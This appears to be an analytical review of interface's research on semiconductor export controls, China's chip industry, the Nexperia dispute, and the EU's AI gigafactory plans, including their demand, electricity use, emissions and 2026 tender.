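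Two of Kleinhans's factual statements to the commission were wrong or doubtful. He said that China had no fabs below 10 nanometres, but six months later he and Lee wrote that SMIC had reportedly begun making 7-nanometre chips in the second quarter of 2021. He also said that China's three largest packaging companies had 35 percent of the world contract market. In the 2021 revenue figures he and Lee later published, the three companies earned 34 percent of the combined revenue of themselves and their two biggest rivals, so their share of the whole market was at most 34 percent.

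### Where China is strong and where it is stuck

In January 2022, Kleinhans and Lee argued in *Europe's dependence on Chinese semiconductor manufacturing* that Europe relied increasingly on China to make its chips, above all for assembly, testing and packaging. In December, they published the EU-funded *China Semiconductor Observatory Baseline Report 2022*, which sets out three fields where Chinese companies would probably keep gaining ground and three where they would probably still need foreign suppliers in 2030.

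Mature-node manufacturing is China's first strength. Kleinhans and Lee expected about half of the automotive chip market to depend on mature processes even in 2030, and the October controls did not target these processes. According to Rhodium Group, China had about 30 percent of world capacity at 50 to 180 nanometres in March 2023 and could reach 35 percent within five years. China was due to add 900,000 wafers a month at these nodes, compared with 1.1 million in the rest of the world. These forecasts assume that companies build every fab they have announced, which chipmakers often fail to do.

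More capacity in China gives European companies cheaper chips and tougher competitors. During the shortages, customers of STMicroelectronics waited a year or more for many of its microcontrollers. The Chinese company GigaDevice sold chips that often fitted the same sockets, and its microcontroller revenue tripled from $122 million in 2020 to $363 million in 2021. American and European politicians have since accused China of building far more capacity than the market needs. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* (2024) found little sign of this at existing fabs, where the utilisation rates that SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip reported were moving towards the global average. Those figures come from the companies themselves and do not cover fabs still under construction.

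China's other two strengths are packaging and chip design. It had 134 packaging plants, more than any other country. Kleinhans and Lee listed more than 20 recent Chinese chips or chip families and found that the October controls had so far affected only Biren's. In *Challenges of a rising Chinese chip design ecosystem* (January 2023), they called it highly likely that Chinese designers would gain world market share this decade, and complained that the draft EU Chips Act ignored most of the consequences. TechNode's *China's chip design progress in 2025* (2025) reports design revenue of about $118 billion for the year, up 29.8 percent, spread over 3,901 companies, most of them small. World chip sales rose by about a quarter in the same year, though, so the gain in share was modest.

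The three weaknesses were cutting-edge manufacturing, design software and production machines. Five years after SMIC introduced its 28-nanometre process, it earned less than 10 percent of its revenue from chips made with that process or finer ones. Kleinhans and Lee inferred that SMIC was concentrating on older chips, but added that this could change if the Chinese state put strategy before profit. That caveat proved important less than a year later, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

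Design software looked like the safer chokepoint. *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?* (Kleinhans, 2022) estimated that China spent between $1.37 billion and $1.89 billion on such software in 2021, at least three-quarters of that with the three leading vendors. Kleinhans thought it highly unlikely that China would have rival software covering the whole design process before 2030, because Chinese vendors could no longer work with the most advanced foundries. He advised Washington to restrict the software for cutting-edge chips and fund open-source tools for older ones, which would help start-ups and universities. Chinese designers can download open-source tools too, so the policy would lower costs for them as well as for American designers, in the part of the market where China is already strongest.

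### The lithography test

Rühlig's *Reverse Dependency* (2024), a collection published by the German Council on Foreign Relations, looks for European technologies on which China depends. Of its twelve cases, only lithography, the technology behind ASML's machines, could let Europe hold back China's wider technological development. In the lithography chapter, Kleinhans and Lee distinguish between what a Chinese machine can do according to its specifications and what a fab will actually use.

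China's main lithography company, SMEE, published tests of a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011. By 2024 it had apparently sold only a handful of these machines, and Chinese fabs did not seem to use them in production. Chinese companies had meanwhile announced or opened at least 22 fabs for chips of 90 to 180 nanometres, which would have been natural customers. Kleinhans and Lee argue that SMEE failed because Chinese fabs wanted the best equipment and bought it abroad. Machine makers improve a machine by watching it run in a busy fab, so domestic suppliers had little chance to improve theirs.

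This explanation implies that export controls can backfire. ASML competes with SMEE for every order on the machines it may sell in China, and banning those sales gives SMEE the customers it lacked. Kleinhans and Lee expected Chinese versions of the older machines that ASML can still sell to gain ground by 2035. They thought Chinese companies were unlikely to win a meaningful share of the market for the more precise immersion machines, of which ASML sold 125 in 2023 and Nikon nine. They thought it highly unlikely that an entirely Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine would be ready for production.

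Their earlier forecast for extreme ultraviolet was partly wrong. In 2022 they doubted that China would have even a prototype by 2030, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built one that generated the necessary light, though it had not yet produced working chips. The forecast about production in 2035 is still open. ASML took many years to get from a prototype to a machine that fabs could rely on.

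### Chip diplomacy

Because export controls work poorly without allies, the programme also examined what governments had agreed with one another. *Chip Diplomacy* (Hess and Kleinhans, 2023) profiles nine partnerships, based on more than 150 public documents. Five are EU partnerships with India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The other four are US partnerships with Japan, South Korea and, in two separate forums, India. To be included, a partnership had to mention chips explicitly, aim to strengthen cooperation in the value chain, and have clear objectives with concrete plans for reaching them. The paper compares what the partners promised on policy, research, commerce, crisis preparation and training.

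They found that the EU mainly sought joint research, early warning of shortages and openness about subsidies, in line with the priorities of its Chips Act. The United States wanted to move production out of China, especially packaging work that would cost too much at home, and so promoted joint ventures in countries such as India. South Korea, for example, set up a working group with Washington on export controls, which had hit the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, but agreed with Brussels only to "exchange views" on them. Most partnerships did not mention training, although the industry expects to need about a million more workers by 2030.

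Hess and Kleinhans did not apply their criteria very strictly. They include the EU-India council among the nine partnerships, but list only one objective for it, signing a memorandum on chips, and find nothing clear on research, commerce, crises or training. They also acknowledge that governments keep some talks secret. This secrecy matters a great deal here because the deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines probably had more effect than any of the nine partnerships, and the Dutch prime minister refused to discuss the negotiations in public. A study of public documents can show what governments want to be seen doing together, but it will tend to miss agreements that hurt a third country.

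### Nexperia

In 2025 a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia tested the dependence that Kleinhans and Lee had described. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that cars use by the hundred. It processes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sends about 70 percent of the resulting chips to China for packaging, mainly at its own plant in Dongguan. The Chinese group Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019, and the US government put Wingtech on its trade blacklist in December 2024.

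On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a company already on it, which included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law to gain the power to block major decisions at Nexperia, citing poor management and the risk that know-how would leave Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Dongguan plant from exporting its chips, so the company could still make wafers in Europe but could not deliver most of its finished chips. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico later that month.

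The ban ended through a bargain between the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China began to allow exports for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. Nexperia remained divided. Its European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and its Chinese side looked for wafers in China. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

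S&P Global was less alarmed by the episode because substitutes for Nexperia's chips were available. Several companies make similar diodes and transistors, which are much easier to produce than leading-edge processors. But a carmaker has to test and approve a new supplier before using its parts, and Honda ran out of chips before it could do so. China's leverage therefore lasted about as long as it takes to approve a replacement, which is months, whereas a country cut off from ASML's best machines faces a delay of a decade or more. That was still enough to make The Hague back down. New European fabs would not have helped, since Nexperia already had European wafers, and Hess and Kleinhans had noted in 2023 that subsidies in Europe and America were attracting fabs but not packaging plants.

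### Do the controls slow China down?

Export controls matter for AI because training and running large models takes many accelerators. In its 2025 brief on AI gigafactories (the large, publicly supported computing clusters that the EU plans), the programme writes that the controls constrain the computing power of Chinese labs. It seems to have published little else on controls since the lithography chapter of May 2024, and no full study of the later American rules.

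The evidence that controls slow China is strongest in manufacturing. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. Software is a further obstacle. China's chip designers still lack an equivalent to CUDA, the Nvidia software on which most AI developers rely, even though their annual revenue is close to a trillion yuan, according to DIGITIMES's *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion*.

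The combined revenue of China's five largest makers of chipmaking equipment more than quadrupled from 5.8 billion yuan in 2018 to 24.5 billion in 2022, while the world market grew by 67 percent. An article in *American Affairs*, a US policy journal, argued that the chokepoint strategy has failed because Chinese officials and companies responded so effectively. CSIS, a Washington think tank, took Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip as a sign that China's gap with the rest of the world had narrowed despite the controls.

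The phone chip is weaker evidence than it looks. TSMC made its own first 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, and Kleinhans had written in 2022 that a ban on those machines would hold China at around 7 nanometres, the level SMIC reached. The growth of the Chinese machine makers is stronger evidence, but most of it came before October 2022, and Beijing had been subsidising domestic equipment since 2008. The earlier measures against Huawei and SMIC probably gave Chinese fabs a reason of their own to buy Chinese machines, which years of subsidy had not done. Controls can slow China's AI labs now but strengthen its equipment industry over the following decade. Whether that trade-off is good for Washington depends largely on how much it values a lead in AI over the next few years.

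Chinese labs have also been able to get around the chip ban by renting time on Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, because export controls govern where a chip goes. In December 2022, Kleinhans and Lee noted a related gap, that the controls applied to China as a place and might not stop Chinese companies from acting abroad.

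## AI computing capacity in Europe: demand, electricity and emissions

Europe can buy the AI accelerators that the United States withholds from China. The programme's most recent studies examine whether Europe has enough customers and electricity to use them on the scale the EU plans.

The EU supports two kinds of computing centre for AI. The smaller kind, the AI factory, builds on a public supercomputer and offers researchers, start-ups and small companies computing time, data and technical help. The EU has chosen 19, each with up to 25,000 H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator that went on sale in 2022. The larger kind, the AI gigafactory, is meant for training and running the most advanced AI models. In April 2025 the Commission proposed five, each with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third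 of the capital cost.

### Who would use a gigafactory?

Accelerators are expensive and age quickly, so private companies try to line up customers before they build a large cluster. In *Built for Purpose?*, a brief from interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Hess and Sieker (2025) argue that the Commission instead treated a shortage of computing power as the main reason for Europe's weakness in AI and gave little thought to who would use the new supply.

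Few labs could use a gigafactory's full capacity. According to the research group Epoch AI, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the calculations in a training run, by October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first, in March 2023. American labs trained 28 of the 36, Chinese labs six and the French company Mistral two. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because many Chinese labs do not publish how much computing power they use.

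A gigafactory with 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days, if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training. A lab that trained ten such models a year would occupy the site for about a month. Leading labs need far more computing power. At the growth rate Hess and Sieker cite, 4.4 times a year, the largest runs grew about 45-fold between March 2023 and October 2025, and a run that much larger would take about four months. The list of 36 models therefore probably overstates how many labs could keep a gigafactory busy.

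Hess and Sieker also mapped existing and planned clusters of more than 30,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the most common accelerators) in the United States and Europe. Some AI labs build their own clusters, as xAI did with Colossus in Memphis. All 15 clusters of this type on the map are American. Other labs act as anchor customers, committing to most or all of a cluster that another company builds. OpenAI has done this with Microsoft and Oracle, and Mistral with Fluidstack, which plans a gigawatt campus near Paris. The owners of the remaining clusters rent out capacity to many clients on demand. They are mostly hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, or neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out GPUs.

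The map is useful for understanding these business models, but it is a poor measure of capacity because more than half of its 47 entries give no chip count and many are for projects that have only been announced. It also gives two dates for xAI's expansion to a million H100 equivalents, 2029 in one table and 2026 in another.

Hess and Sieker think a European anchor customer is very unlikely, because Europe's only leading lab, Mistral, already has a supplier. They recommend that gigafactories instead serve many smaller clients, such as companies, start-ups and universities. Such a gigafactory would probably no longer train the most advanced models. It would also compete with neoclouds, which are often cheaper and sometimes European. Hess and Sieker advise it to compete on service, by offering ready-made software, helping newcomers and perhaps focusing on one industry, such as cars in Germany.

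They propose three tests for any bid. It should estimate its expected workload and show evidence of commitments, such as letters of intent. Its goal should suit Europe's existing AI industry. It should explain what it offers that hyperscalers and neoclouds do not.

The case against counting on a European anchor customer is strong, but the case for serving many smaller clients instead is weaker. Hess and Sieker do not estimate how much computing power those clients would use, and they admit that this is difficult to assess. If the clients would use little, a site built for them could be as empty as one waiting for a lab, and the EU should build fewer or smaller sites.

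Later events have added to the doubts about anchor customers. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka 2026), the programme's study of AI and electricity, reports that Mistral has committed €1.2 billion to another cluster, in Sweden. OpenAI paused a British data centre in April 2026, citing electricity costs and regulation. Soon afterwards it pulled back from its investment in Norway, where Hess and Sieker's map lists it as the anchor customer for 100,000 H100 equivalents. Nowicka still counted Mistral as Europe's only frontier lab.

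The largest clusters have also outgrown the planned gigafactories. Colossus had 100,000 H100 equivalents in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that its successor had 946 megawatts of computing equipment by September 2026, several times what a gigafactory would need. Meanwhile, the EU widened its legal definition of a gigafactory in January 2026 to cover large-scale inference (running finished models for users) as well as training. Inference is closer to what most European clients need.

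### From the rack to the grid

A gigafactory with enough clients still needs a grid connection. New sites in Europe's main data centre markets (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) wait seven to ten years for one on average. Nowicka argues that AI clusters load the grid differently from ordinary data centres, and that the choice of clients affects how they load it.

A server rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, draws 5 to 15 kilowatts in a traditional data centre and 30 to 120 kilowatts in an AI cluster. Thousands of accelerators work on the same task and constantly exchange results, so engineers pack them close together to keep the connections short. Each accelerator draws between 300 and 1,200 watts and runs near its limit for days or weeks during training.

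Nowicka divides a cluster into five subsystems:

- **Compute** consists of the servers with their accelerators. It takes 55 to 65 percent of the site's power at peak.
- **Memory and storage** keep the accelerators supplied with data. Their share is hard to isolate, partly because the fastest memory sits inside the accelerator's own package.
- **Cooling** takes as little as 7 percent at the most efficient sites and much more at older ones. Above about 30 kilowatts per rack, air struggles to remove the heat, so operators pump liquid through plates on the chips or submerge whole servers.
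- **Networking** connects the accelerators with one another and takes 8 to 10 percent of the computing equipment's power.
- **Power delivery** converts the grid's alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips use. Conventional data centres lose 8 to 11 percent of their power this way, and AI clusters probably lose more.

The load on the grid also depends on whether a data centre is training AI models or running them for users, which is called inference. Training draws high and nearly constant power. It can take place far from cities, where electricity is cheaper, and can in principle pause when the grid is under strain and resume from a saved checkpoint. The load from inference varies with demand. Chatbots may receive three times as many requests at peak as in quiet hours, and coding assistants more than 30 times as many. Live users expect a quick answer, so their requests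 cannot be postponed and are better handled at a site near them, often where the grid is already congested.

Nowicka applies this to the multi-client site that Hess and Sieker expect. It would mostly do inference and would need enough accelerators for its busiest hour. Utilisation, the share of the accelerators' capacity that does useful work, is often only 30 to 40 percent in such clusters. Public funding could lower it further, because if public bodies and investors have guaranteed access to their own share, the operator cannot freely lend their idle accelerators to others. Nowicka calls this the "self-hosting trap". The grid operator must keep the full contracted capacity available, even if the site rarely uses it.

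Nowicka overstates parts of this argument. She writes that a gigafactory at 40 percent utilisation would use nearly its full power, but by her own figures an eight-GPU server draws 4 to 6 kilowatts in inference and 7 to 8 in training. An underused cluster therefore wastes electricity, but less than she suggests. She also warns of sudden swings in demand, using a chart of one GPU whose power jumps about every 25 seconds. GPUs in a single training run do tend to move together, but thousands of GPUs serving unrelated users will not all jump at once. In a British trial, a cluster running jobs of different priority cut its load by 10 to 40 percent for ten hours while its most important jobs kept 99 percent of their performance. Sites with many clients may therefore be more flexible than Nowicka allows.

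### How much power a gigafactory needs

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts. GPUs account for roughly 40 percent of a large AI site's peak power, so the whole site draws about 175 megawatts at peak.

Nowicka's own estimate is more than 200 megawatts. The gap may come from the difference between rated and actual power. An eight-GPU H100 server has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts but drew 7.9 in a measured training run. The 12,500 servers in a gigafactory would draw about 99 megawatts at the measured power and 128 at the rated maximum. If servers take 60 percent of the site's power, the whole site would need about 165 megawatts at the measured power and 213 at the rated maximum.

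Nvidia's later Blackwell chips draw up to 1,000 watts each. A site with 100,000 of them would need 100 megawatts for the chips and about 250 in total, if chips still account for 40 percent of the site's power. But the EU's threshold is measured in H100 equivalents, and a Blackwell chip does more computing than an H100. If it does twice as much, 50,000 chips would be enough, and the site would need about 125 megawatts. A bidder with a limited grid connection could therefore qualify by buying newer chips. Europe might not save electricity, however, because operators tend to use more efficient chips to do more computing.

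EU rules currently judge data centres mainly by how efficiently the building runs. The usual measure, power usage effectiveness, divides a site's total energy use by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A site with excellent cooling and idle GPUs can score well. Nowicka wants EU law to treat large AI clusters as a separate category and make operators publish their utilisation and the computing work they get from each megawatt-hour. Regulators could later set a minimum. She also recommends that governments:

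- assess the effect on the grid before they approve or support a site
- consider requiring operators to reduce their load at certain times
- ask operators how they divide capacity between types of work and users
- set up a joint working group of energy officials, digital officials and grid operators.

Publishing utilisation is probably the most useful of these ideas, since neither study has good data on how busy European clusters are. Compliance may be a problem, because only 36 percent of the data centres covered by existing EU reporting rules took part in the first round. A minimum utilisation requirement is riskier, because an operator could meet it by running work of little value, which would waste electricity.

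### Emissions from making the chips

Manufacturing accelerators also causes emissions. The programme's Semiconductor Emission Explorer compiles the greenhouse gas data that chipmakers report and separates a fab's direct emissions from those of the power stations that supply it. Many of the direct emissions are fluorinated gases, which fabs use to etch circuits and clean deposition machines. Some of these gases warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and part of what a fab uses escapes unless equipment destroys it first.

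Direct emissions from fabs are rising again, most likely because fabs make more chips and advanced chips need more rounds of deposition and etching. Renewable electricity does not reduce these emissions. Companies often estimate their gas emissions with standard factors instead of measuring them, so comparisons between companies are rough. Nowicka's study covers only the electricity that clusters use. A gigafactory that runs entirely on Swedish hydropower could still have caused considerable emissions in Taiwan if its accelerators were made there.

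### The 2026 call for gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. *Tender Specifications* (2026), from EuroHPC JU, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating countries, requires at least 75,000 H100 equivalents at each of four medium-sized sites and at least 100,000 at each of three large ones. All seven would together have at least 600,000. The neocloud Sesterce has announced a million in eastern France by 2030. If Sesterce builds them, the gigafactories will face a strong competitor. The gigafactories may also struggle if Sesterce cannot find enough customers, since demand may be too low for them as well.

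The sites would grow in two phases. A medium-sized site could start with about as many accelerators as JUPITER, a German supercomputer with some 24,000 H100 equivalents. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), each medium-sized site could receive €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second, and each large site twice as much. EU funding for all seven sites would total €5 billion. Member states would match it, and the EU hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Only the €1 billion in EU funding for the first phase is firm, because the other €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget.

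The EU and the member states would spend this money on computing time once the sites are running. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's purchases may equal at most 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Public authorities would become an anchor customer, an option that Hess and Sieker's two scenarios leave out. Bidders must also find customers for the rest of the capacity and provide letters of intent or contracts as evidence, much as Hess and Sieker had asked. The EU still wants sites that can train very large models, so the call does less to meet Hess and Sieker's test of a realistic goal. Starting small reduces the risk, since governments can see how much a site is used before they pay to expand it.

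Gigafactory operators would have at most 18 months from signing the contract to start work, far less than the usual wait for a grid connection in the main markets, so bidders need sites that already have power or will get it soon. The call lets a consortium spread its capacity over several countries, though at least one site must reach gigafactory size. Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, Nscale and two other companies plan a bid with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Hess and Sieker had named Nscale as one of the European neoclouds that gigafactories would have to compete with.

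Early interest in AI gigafactories was high, with 76 expressions of interest in 2025. Yet in October 2026 Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the deadline would move from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids is weak evidence that interest had fallen, because bidders often wait until the last days. The second delay is more significant. In November EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to commit their money, but kept the 3 December deadline for large sites.

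Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, calls access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's retreat from Britain and Norway gives this view some support, since it shows that a foreign lab can cancel its plans for its own reasons. A public site would also give European start-ups an alternative if American cloud companies raised prices or cut them off. These arguments support having some secure capacity in Europe, but they don't show that seven sites of this size are the right amount.

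Others object to who would benefit. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, compares the scheme to a public subsidy for private enterprise. Open Future points out that the tender allows American hyperscalers to be anchor customers and exempts some of their services from the sovereignty conditions. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for about 65 percent of European data centre demand by 2028. If they also fill the gigafactories, that would solve the problem of empty sites that Hess and Sieker raise, but it would remove much of the reason for public support.

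The accelerators will also come from American companies (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies. The tender requires a European operator, keeps data under EU law and asks for a plan to run on European software by the fourth year, but it only encourages bidders to add European-designed chips over time. The US government could therefore still block new accelerators, spare parts or software updates. Chips already in Europe would keep working for a while, so users of a gigafactory would have more time to adapt than users of an American cloud service, which could cut off their access overnight.
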